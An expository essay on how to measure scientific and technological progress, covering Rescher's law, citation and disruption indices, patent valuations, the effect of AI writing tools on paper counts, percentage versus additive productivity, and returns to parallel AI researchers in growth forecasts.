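Michalska-Smith and Allesina, in *And, not or*, note that earlier studies found that scientists who write more papers also tend to write better ones, although scientists often perceive a trade-off between quantity and quality. That evidence does not settle what happens when writing a paper becomes easier for everyone.

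### Rescher's law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that the better a class of findings is, the more slowly it grows. If a science has produced *N* findings in total, the number that reach a given level of quality is:

N_q = N^q, with *q* between 0 and 1

A higher standard means a lower *q*. Rescher replaced the power with a logarithm for first-rate findings, the top category, so their number grows like log *N*. The table uses natural logarithms.

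| Findings that are at least | Formula | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | N | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | +100% |
| Significant | N^(3/4) | 1,000 | 31,623 | +68% |
| Important | N^(1/2) | 100 | 1,000 | +41% |
| Very important | N^(1/4) | 10 | 32 | +19% |
| First-rate | log N | 9 | 14 | +0.7 findings |

Rescher reasons that each advance uses up what scientists can reach with their present instruments and effort, so the next one requires more resources. In *Epistemetrics*, he calls the slower growth of better findings "quality retardation". He also connects logarithmic returns with linear growth of knowledge, so first-rate findings arrive at a steady pace if the total number of findings grows exponentially. If scientists instead produce the same number of findings every year, each first-rate finding takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

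Data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics fit the general pattern, although a square-root law seems to fit the early phase of each discipline better. However, the number of important findings the law predicts depends on how historians divide a science into fields. A science with 10,000 findings should contain 100 important ones, but if the same science is treated as two fields with 5,000 findings each, the law gives about 71 for each field, or 141 in total. The more general claim that better findings grow more slowly does not depend on these divisions.

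A more serious limitation for measuring progress is that *N*^*q* and log *N* are both monotone rescalings of the paper count, so they add no information about quality. If a writing tool filled the journals with a million worthless papers, the formula would still show an increase in first-rate findings. Detecting a change in quality requires evidence about the papers themselves.

### Citations relative to the field

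Citations are the most widely available evidence of this kind, but raw counts favour older papers and fields with long reference lists. The usual correction divides a paper's citations, *c*, by the average for papers of the same field and year:

normalised score = c / c̄

A mathematics paper with 12 citations scores 3 if the average for its field and year is 4, while a biology paper with 60 citations scores 2 if the average for its field and year is 30.

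This works for comparing universities or authors within a year, but it can't show whether a field is progressing faster. The scores in every field and year average 1 by construction, so their sum is the number of papers. A field that publishes 1,000 brilliant papers one year and 1,000 mediocre ones the next gets a total of 1,000 both times. Some analysts normalise on the citing side instead, dividing one unit of credit among each new paper's references. The total credit given in a year is then also a count of papers, in this case the new papers that have references.

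A more familiar criticism is that citations measure attention instead of value. Supporters of citation measures can cite Traag and Waltman's 2019 study of Britain's national research assessment, which found that these measures agreed well with peer review in some fields, including physics, when comparing whole institutions. That supports using citations to rank institutions at one time, but comparing one decade with another is a different task.

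### Patent values from share prices

Prices put inventions from different years in the same unit. Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated the value of about 1.8 million American patents from the stock market's reaction when the patent office granted them. They took the return on the company's shares over the day of the grant and the two days after it, after subtracting the return of the market as a whole. Most of this return is noise, so they used a statistical model to estimate *v*, the part that the patent news explains. The value of each patent is then:

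value = v × M / (n(1 − π))

*M* is the company's market value and *n* is the number of patents it received that day. The factor 1 − π corrects for what investors already expected. About 56% of applications succeeded, so a grant should raise the company's market value by only the remaining 44% of the patent's value. If a company worth $10 billion receives two patents and the model's estimate of the resulting gain is 0.1%, the gain is $10 million, or $5 million per patent. Dividing by 0.44 gives a value of about $11 million per patent.

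The median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars and the mean was $10.3 million, so value is concentrated here too. Patents that later received more citations tended to have higher estimated values.

These figures depend heavily on company size. In the model, patent news accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance in returns on those days. The estimate of *v* therefore varies little from patent to patent, and a company ten times as large gets values roughly ten times as high. When Kogan and colleagues assigned random grant dates to the patents to test whether the results were an artefact, the connection with citations largely disappeared. So the returns contain some information, although individual estimates are imprecise.

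The dollar estimates also measure private value, which is what the patent's owner gains. A patent that mainly takes customers from a rival can be worth a lot to its owner and little to society, while other firms may collect most of the benefit of a basic discovery. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and examine the effect on competitors separately. The estimates measure business value rather than knowledge, as does a customer's willingness to pay for a better model.

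### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

Experts can judge scientific importance directly. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen asked 93 physicists at leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. They used 1,370 comparisons to calculate how often each decade's discoveries beat those of other decades.

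In physics, discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s ranked highest, and later decades did not regain that level. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine found a slight improvement over time. Because the number of scientists and their funding grew enormously over the century, Collison and Nielsen concluded that major discoveries had become far more expensive. Their argument requires only that the importance of discoveries has not kept up with spending, even if it has not declined.

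The Nobel prizes are a poor sample for this purpose. Each subject gets one prize a year, so if the amount of prize-worthy work doubled, the only effect would be stiffer competition. The prizes also leave out computer science and most other new fields. Collison and Nielsen accept that science may appear to slow because researchers concentrate too much on established fields. Physicists may also favour the quantum mechanics they learned as students, and older discoveries have had longer to prove useful. The survey left out discoveries made since 1990, few of which had won prizes by the time it was run, but the 1920s still have an advantage over the 1970s.

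The results also don't measure how much more important one discovery is than another. If discoveries from one decade win 60% of their comparisons, the odds in their favour are 1.5 to 1. As with chess ratings, such odds can be turned into a scale, but that scale measures how consistently judges prefer one discovery to another. A discovery that is slightly but clearly more important can win as often as one that is far more important.

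### The disruption index

Citation networks contain information that a citation count discards. Suppose that a later paper cites a discovery but none of the work it was built on. The discovery may have replaced that earlier work. The disruption index, also called the CD index, turns this idea into a number:

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. The index usually covers the five years after publication. It ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when none cites the references. With *F* = 10, *B* = 5 and *R* = 35, the index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 35), or 0.1.

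In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Average disruptiveness fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to values near zero, as Curry and Waltman recount in *Disruption eruption* (2026).

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the original charts. They make up 4.3% of the papers but contribute about 0.043 to the average, and a typical average is only about 0.04. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers listed as having no references and found that 93 did have them.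 Such errors became rarer over time, which lowered the average. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost completely disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics used a worse database. About 20% of its entries were not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides, which, like most books of that kind, list no references. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in the original study's database, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also ran the critics' own regression, which adjusts for papers without references, and still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 from 1945 to 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate.

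Part of the disagreement is about scale. Park and colleagues report a fall of 15.5 percentile points on the critics' dataset without zero-reference papers. But papers cluster so tightly on the raw index that a rise of 0.082 would lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile. A large fall in percentiles can therefore be nearly invisible in the raw average, the measure Holst and colleagues plotted.

Both sides published in *Nature* in August 2026, but their universities still describe the result differently. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*, the correction removes almost the entire decline. INSEAD, Park's business school, says more than 100 studies support the original finding. Curry and Waltman do not think the exchange settled the matter. Some decline seems likely, but the original figure of 90% is hard to defend.

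Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the interpretation altogether. One reason for doubt is that *R* grows as the literature expands and authors cite more. If *R* in the example rises from 35 to 185 and nothing else changes, the index falls from 0.1 to 0.025, although the same number of papers build on the discovery in the same way. Park and colleagues answer that a version without *R* also declines, but stays flat when they randomly rearrange the citations.

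Even an undisputed decline in average disruptiveness would not show that progress slowed. According to INSEAD's summary, breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. Under Rescher's law, that share would shrink even if first-rate findings arrived at a constant pace. Park and colleagues also cite studies that find rising disruptiveness in young fields, including AI.

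### Paper counts after AI writing tools

Language models have made papers easier to write. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used changes in word frequencies to estimate that these models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used similar traces in abstracts to identify when authors began writing with a model, and compared them with similar authors who had not. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and by 60% on the social science archive SSRN. The data end in June 2024. They do not establish that using a model caused the increase, since authors may start using one just when they have several papers to write.

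The increase in the number of papers did not reflect an increase in their quality. Complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Complex prose had been a rough sign of careful work, but it stopped being one as the number of papers rose.

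The effect on science as a whole was smaller, at least until 2025. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. The number of papers appeared to grow faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, but growth changed little in mathematics outside Asia. They attribute a jump in health and life sciences to recovery from the pandemic. Vocabulary, structure and the density of technical terms mostly followed earlier trends. This is reassuring about how papers are written, but papers with weak results can also have a normal structure and plenty of technical terms.

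Researchers may also be crowding into the same topics, which would make each additional paper less valuable. Huxiu's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026) describes a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI tools published more and were cited more, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. Bekkerman and colleagues also find narrowing in computer science, but it began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

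Conference submissions have since grown much faster. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000, about double the year before, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. ICLR received 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Some of the papers are plainly unfinished. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with results that were left blank or stated to be placeholders. Shah does not claim that AI wrote them, and little can be inferred about the other submissions from 20 papers out of 60,000.

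STOC had about 800 submissions for its 2025 and 2026 editions (apparently 800 each, since the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027). To hold the number down, the organisers limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. The STOC list for 2027 still contains 1,665 papers.

Research in theoretical computer science may well have sped up, but this doubling can't show by how much. A STOC submission used to be fairly good evidence that someone had understood a problem and spent months on it. The organisers now say that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and they expect many more mediocre papers. The 865 additional submissions could therefore include both major results and papers that add almost nothing. A forecaster who used the count as *A* in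 a growth model would treat them all as equal progress.

The same change can distort measures of research input, because some estimates of returns to research use the number of paper authors as a proxy for labour. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of co-authors on computer science papers from Asia began to rise faster after 2022. If researchers add their names to more of one another's papers, the count of author names rises even if the number of researchers does not.

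## Proportional or additive progress in other technologies

Papers and citations are hard to convert into a measure of progress, but the output of some technologies can be measured in natural units, such as transistors, bushels or years of life. Economists have used long records of these outputs to study whether research is becoming less productive. Their answer depends on whether they define steady progress as gaining the same percentage every year or the same amount.

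### Research productivity as a growth rate

The best-known study is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which appeared in a final version in 2020. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it:

research productivity = ((dA/dt)/A) / S

*A* is the level of the technology and *S* is the number of researchers. Under this definition, one idea is whatever raises *A* by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues call this "just a convenient definition" and say that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They chose the definition to test an assumption made in many theories of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate.

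To measure effort, they divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000, and later $80 million when they earn $80,000. Its effort is 1,000 effective researchers both times. The method also counts spending on equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

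The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Effective research effort rose 18-fold by 2014, but density grew no faster, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Depending on whose research is counted, the fall across the industry ranges from 8-fold on the narrowest measure to 26-fold on the broadest.

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For corn, research on better seeds rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009 while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. It fell 12-fold if the effort also includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides. But on this broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose.

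Bloom and colleagues measure progress across the whole economy with total factor productivity (TFP). The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes TFP as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Economists calculate it by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from economic growth. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that fall, and the increase in effort accounts for the rest.

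In medicine, Bloom and colleagues switch to absolute units, because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. They estimate the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease, and divide by the number of publications or clinical trials about it. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over 1. For heart disease, years saved per trial fell 25-fold between 1968 and 2011. Because the units are absolute, measuring progress in percentages can't have caused these declines, but the publication counts may have contributed. If researchers now publish more papers for the same amount of work, the count overstates how much effort has grown.

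### The same records in absolute units

Clancy illustrates the dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research as a whole stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 to 150. Suppose that 100 researchers had produced all of this progress:

| Yield (bushels per acre) | Yearly gain | Growth rate | Growth per 100 researchers | Bushels per 100 researchers |
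|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5 |

Research productivity stays constant when measured in bushels, but when measured in percentages it falls by a third by the time yields reach 150, and by two thirds if the same trend continues to 300. Clancy warns that the real calculation is less simple. One complication is that, in Bloom and colleagues' figures, research aimed specifically at corn grew a great deal even though agricultural research as a whole did not.

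Multiplying percentage productivity by the level of the technology converts the published results to absolute productivity. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a rise of roughly three million-fold, so an 18-fold fall in percentage productivity is a rise of about 160,000-fold in transistors added per researcher. Corn yields only about doubled, so the 52-fold fall in percentage productivity is a fall of about 26-fold in absolute productivity. The economy's yearly gains in TFP have been roughly constant in absolute terms since about 1930, while research effort rose 23-fold, so the gain per researcher fell about 23-fold.

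| Technology | Percentage gain per researcher | Absolute gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Fell 18-fold | Rose about 160,000-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research, 1969–2009 | Fell 52-fold | Fell about 26-fold |
| American economy, 1930s–2000s | Fell 41-fold | Fell about 23-fold |

So the choice of unit reverses the conclusion for chips but not for corn or the economy. The difference comes from β, the idea-difficulty parameter in the growth equation. When λ is 1, percentage productivity falls whenever β is above 0, but absolute productivity falls only when β is above 1. In their online appendix, where they try other wage series, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 for chip density, 2.5 for the economy, and 6.4 for corn when only seed research is counted.

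Research productivity in chips fell quickly each year because density doubled unusually often. With a β of 0.2, it fell by only 13% for each doubling. In the economy, where β is 2.5, one doubling of TFP reduces research productivity by 82%. But these figures compare a doubling of transistor density with a doubling of TFP, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

### Philippon's case for additive growth

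*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, not by the roughly constant percentage that growth theory has assumed since the 1950s. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it gains about 0.0245 every year. That is 2.45% at first, but only about half as much 40 years later, when TFP has doubled. In this account, productivity growth has slowed in percentage terms because the same yearly gain is added to a larger total.

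A slow exponential is almost straight over a few decades, so additive and exponential models both fit past data well. Philippon therefore compares their forecasts. Both models fit American TFP from 1947 to 1983, but when extended to 2019, the additive model stays close to the actual figures while the exponential is far too high. A second test covers 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. For every year, Philippon estimates the recent trend from earlier data, as a yearly amount in one model and a yearly percentage in the other, and forecasts TFP ten years ahead. The additive forecasts were more accurate in all 23 countries. For the United States, their typical error was 8.6% of average TFP, compared with 10.7% for the exponential forecasts. At 20 years, the errors were 14.5% and 20.9%.

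Growth has sped up at several points over the centuries. The yearly gain in American TFP increased around 1930, after the spread of electricity. British income per person, which Philippon uses for earlier periods, started to grow in the late seventeenth century and sped up around 1830. An additive model describes the periods between these breaks but can't predict the next one. Philippon finds exponential growth in services hard to imagine "short of a true AI revolution".

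The disagreement is largely about whether an advance makes later advances bigger. A better microscope may lead to new molecules and then to better health, but growth becomes exponential only if the molecules in turn help people build better microscopes. Philippon also considers what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Workers would be twice as productive today under exponential growth, compared with about 15% higher output under additive growth. Philippon finds the doubling implausible, as many readers probably would, but this appeal to intuition adds little to the forecasting tests.

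Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeat the comparison with Bayesian methods and let the trend in each model drift over time. American data up to 1960 do not favour either model. With data up to 2022, the probability of the additive model is close to 1, even for someone who started out strongly favouring the exponential. They regard the straight line as a useful approximation, and accept that the data could also fit a curve that bends upward less strongly than an exponential. In the abstract of the NBER version, they call growth in the United States "conditionally additive" and describe international data as consistent with that model.

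A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a critique from the forum LessWrong that exponentials do better over longer periods in a fair comparison. According to the critique, the straight line's recent success comes more from its assumptions about errors than from its assumptions about growth. This could happen because, in Philippon's own figures, the volatility of American TFP growth fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% after it, while the yearly changes in absolute TFP varied about as much as before. A model that assumes shocks of constant absolute size therefore has an advantage in a Bayesian comparison, even if its trend is no better. This problem affects Philippon's forecasts for 23 countries less, because he scores them by how far they miss the level of TFP.

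The result also depends on how TFP is scaled. In Philippon's main measure, technology multiplies the output of capital and labour together. In many growth theories it multiplies labour alone, and the measure of technology is then TFP raised to the power 1/(1−α), where α is the share of income that goes to capital. If α is 0.3, the power is about 1.43. Raising a straight line to this power turns it into a curve, while an exponential stays exponential. Philippon finds that TFP grows linearly on the first measure if it includes the gains from better education, and on the second if it excludes them. The statistics do not clearly favour either version.

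Additive TFP growth would show that researchers are as productive as ever only if research effort had stayed constant, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that it rose 23-fold. Jones and colleagues respond that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovation and that data from before the war are mostly missing. They suggest a value equivalent to a β of about 1. This could be right if total innovative effort has grown far less than research budgets, but TFP data alone can't show whether it has.

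### Choosing a unit for a purpose

For chips, the percentage is clearly more useful. Adding 2,000 transistors to a chip that has 2,000 doubles its size, and might let it run programs that were impossible before. Adding 2,000 to a chip that has two billion makes no difference anyone would notice. The economists Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that Bloom and colleagues' conclusion about chips depends entirely on the exponential benchmark, since each researcher now adds far more transistors than in the 1970s. Their arithmetic is correct, but what users feel is the proportional improvement. (Even then, density may be the wrong thing to measure. Clancy cites an essay by Kressel, which points out that much chip research aims at other improvements, such as lower energy use.)

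The case for absolute units is stronger for crops and medicine. An extra bushel feeds as many people when yields are 150 bushels as when they are 100, and an extra year of life is no less valuable when life expectancy is higher. The right unit for income is less clear. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on Bloom and colleagues' study, asks why their percentage specification should be the benchmark, and notes that innovations add less to human "utility" now that people are much richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, equal percentage gains in income produce equal gains in well-being, so the percentage is the better unit for judging how much research benefits people.

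Measuring a different output can also change the conclusion. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms produce more patents per unit of research input than before. The relationship between a firm's patents and its growth in labour productivity has stayed fairly steady over four decades, so the extra patents are less likely to be worthless. The growth that patents do not explain has declined. This suggests that Bloom and colleagues' company data, which use sales and similar measures, may partly reflect changes in business conditions rather than in research.

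Guzey and Rischel, whom Clancy also discusses, object that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses, so a study of any one technology will find diminishing returns. This objection applies less to years of life saved, which include the benefits of successive new treatments and still show diminishing returns. Clancy concludes that researchers largely agree that, with few exceptions, constant percentage progress has required growing effort, but disagree about whether this means that ideas are harder to find.

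### A 5:1 ratio in AI research

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, relate the growth of AI research to the growth of computing. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, while computing resources have doubled about every two. To explain this 5:1 ratio, they treat AI research as an industry that combines computing resources *K* with researchers *L*:

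Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

*Y* is yearly output, and *A* here is the productivity of the whole process. In a competitive industry that follows this equation, α is the share of income that goes to capital. Employees receive about 80% of the value added in American research and development, so Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.2. Doubling computing resources then multiplies output by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%, so computing resources must double five times to double output. If they double every two years, this takes ten years.

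They did not adjust α to fit the data on papers and patents, which makes the match more impressive. But the 5:1 ratio holds exactly only if the number of researchers stays constant. If it grows by 3% a year, output doubles in about seven years instead of ten. (Their full model includes the actual growth in the number of computer scientists.)

Douglas and Verstyuk compare this model with six measures of output. It explains 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers, but between 66% and 79% in chess ratings, an image-recognition test, a language test and a combined index of thousands of benchmarks. Growth rates are more informative, because almost any two steadily rising series would agree fairly well. The benchmark measures double every 2.5 to 3 years, far faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI research has taken a growing share of all computing. Chip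 designer Nvidia's revenue rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. If the model assumed faster growth in computing, it would fit the benchmarks and recent patents better, but the number of papers worse.

The measures also use different kinds of scale. Doubling the number of papers has a clear meaning, but the doubling time of a benchmark index depends on how its designers express improvement. This index multiplies together proportional improvements on individual tests. If a model raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, its score improves by 5.6%. If the test reports errors instead, the same change is a fall from 10% to 5%, an improvement of 50%. The index would therefore record about nine times as much progress when the test reports errors, and no fixed ratio between computing and output could hold for both versions.

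### What the unit does to a forecast

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the economy-wide estimates to forecast how AI researchers would affect technology in general, and ask whether AI could produce a century of progress in a decade. Following Bloom and colleagues, they set λ to 3/4 and β to 2.4. If research effort grows 4% a year, roughly its past rate, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

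Their conservative scenario begins when AI contributes as much research effort as humans do. Effort then grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that this would raise productivity about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. Solving their equation exactly from the same starting pace gives about 33-fold, or 280 years.

The result is very sensitive to β. If β were 1, as Jones and colleagues suggest, the same increase in effort from the same starting pace would raise productivity about 1,800-fold. Additive growth is the more optimistic theory here, though it may sound less so, because with a β of 1 each year's gain rises in step with λ-adjusted effort, and past advances reduce it much less than they do with a β of 2.4.

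MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable model, in which ideas accumulate with the logarithm of research effort:

growth rate = θ log S

This could describe research in which AI quickly completes the work that can be done in parallel, and further progress has to wait for experiments that happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the unit of *S* so that 1% more effort initially raises the growth rate by 0.75%, as in the main model, and start from growth of 1.5% a year. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises growth to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the starting rate, but this calculation ignores the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. They accept that a century of progress in a decade is no longer a clear prediction.

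The 19.6% growth rate is also reached only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year and productivity rises 2.9-fold over the decade. This is less than a century of progress at a constant 1.5% a year, which would raise productivity about 4.5-fold. But if productivity instead rose every year by 1.5% of today's level, as in Philippon's model, it would rise only 2.5-fold in a century, less than in the decade.

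| Model | Productivity after ten years | Equivalent years at a constant percentage | Equivalent years at a constant amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 3/4, β = 2.4 | 33-fold | 280 | 2,600 |
| Logarithm of effort | 2.9-fold | 70 | 125 |

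## Returns to more researchers working in parallel

In their main model, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply research effort by ten million and keep λ, the duplication parameter, at 3/4. At any given level of technology, this makes progress about 180,000 times as fast. No research workforce has ever grown by nearly that much, so the forecast extends a relationship that economists have observed only for much smaller changes.

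A milder version of the same extrapolation may soon apply to AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in staff makes progress 32 times as fast. If λ is 0.75, the factor is 178, and at 1.40, the average value used in their own forecast, it is about 16,000.

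### Why ten researchers are rarely ten times as fast

A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same things twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the same isn't guaranteed for research. A second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

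Suppose a field has 100 equally promising directions and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers cover about 9.6 directions on average and 100 researchers cover about 63, so ten times as many people explore 6.6 times as many directions. A thousand researchers cover practically all 100, which is only 1.6 times as many as 100 researchers cover. A manager could reduce the overlap by assigning directions, but coordination gets harder as a team grows. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 contains 4,950.

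Some steps also have to follow one another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science according to which serial work puts a hard upper limit on the gains from parallel work. If a share *s* of a job is serial and *N* workers split the rest equally, then:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1−s)/N)

When 10% of a job is serial, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 workers finish it 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. AI research contains a lot of serial work, because later steps of a training run depend on earlier ones.

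Finally, researchers share a limited number of chips. If the number of researchers grows tenfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a tenth as much computation for experiments. AI systems that do research make this worse because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

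### How the output measure affects the return

Even without these obstacles, the measured return to a larger team depends on how output is measured. Suppose each researcher independently draws one idea at random, and one idea in ten is good enough to clear a fixed bar. The table shows the expected number of ideas that clear the bar. It also shows the expected quality of the best idea under two assumptions about how quality is distributed. In the exponential case, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds *x* falls as e^(−x). In the Pareto case it falls as 1/x², so outstanding ideas are much more common.

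| Researchers | Ideas above the bar | Best idea, exponential | Best idea, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.5 | 56 |

Going from 10 to 100 researchers multiplies the number of good ideas by 10, but the quality of the best idea by about 1.8 in the exponential case and 3.1 in the Pareto case. For large teams, the Pareto factor approaches the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Fitting a power law to these results gives an exponent of 1 for the number of good ideas, 0.5 for the best idea in the Pareto case and 0.25 for the best idea in the exponential case. The exponent in the exponential case keeps falling as teams grow, to 0.16 when going from 100 to 1,000 researchers.

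The last two columns can describe the same ideas on different scales. If *q* follows the exponential distribution, then e^(q/2) follows the Pareto distribution, and this rescaling keeps the ideas in the same order. Two judges could therefore rank every idea identically and still disagree about whether the larger team did 1.8 or 3.1 times as well.

This is consistent with the earlier result that λ stays the same when the scale changes, because λ compares how fast two workforces progress from the same level of technology, whereas the table compares how far they have got after the same time. In this example, ten researchers who each draw one idea a year need ten years to draw 100 ideas, and 100 researchers need one year. The larger team is exactly ten times as fast on every scale, so λ is 1. The quality of the best idea is limited because each new best idea is harder to beat, an effect represented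 by β, the idea-difficulty parameter.

### Kortum's search model

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) bases a theory of growth on this kind of search. Researchers sample possible production techniques at random, and a technique that beats the best existing one leads to a patent. Kortum wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

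After *N* independent draws, the chance that the latest is the best so far is 1/*N*, whatever the distribution. Each new draw is therefore less likely to be a breakthrough. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the number of draws per year grows as fast as the accumulated total, so breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate.

The size of each breakthrough depends on the distribution. With a Pareto distribution of exponent *k*, the best technique after *N* draws has a quality of about N^(1/k). Writing *A* for this quality gives N = A^k, and since *N* rises by *E* a year when *E* researchers draw one idea each:

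dA/dt = (1/k) E A^(1−k)

This is the standard growth equation with λ = 1 and β = k. Sixfold growth in research employment over 40 years is about 4.5% a year, so with *k* = 2 productivity would grow by about 2.2% a year. With an exponential distribution, each breakthrough improves on the last by the same average amount instead of the same average percentage. The same growth in research employment then produces additive progress of the kind Philippon describes. Sustained exponential growth in this model requires a distribution with a Pareto-like upper tail.

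In such a model, all the diminishing returns come from ideas becoming harder to find, because independent draws rule out other obstacles to parallel work. If researchers tend to have the same ideas, or have to wait for one another's results, λ falls below 1.

### Estimates of λ

Historical data on AI provide little information about λ by itself because, as Cunningham and colleagues also find, steady growth identifies only the ratio λ/β. That ratio is enough to calculate *r* if the conversion into labour is known, but not to predict how progress would respond to a sudden jump in the workforce.

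If one forecaster sets λ and β to 1 and another sets both to 0.5, both expect software quality to grow exactly as fast as research effort, so a record of steady growth can't show which forecaster is right. Their forecasts differ if software has been doubling in quality every year and the workforce then suddenly grows tenfold and stays at that size. The first forecaster expects software to become 7.9 times as good over the next year, and the second expects 4.4 times. After about four years the second forecast overtakes the first, because its lower β means that ideas become harder to find more slowly.

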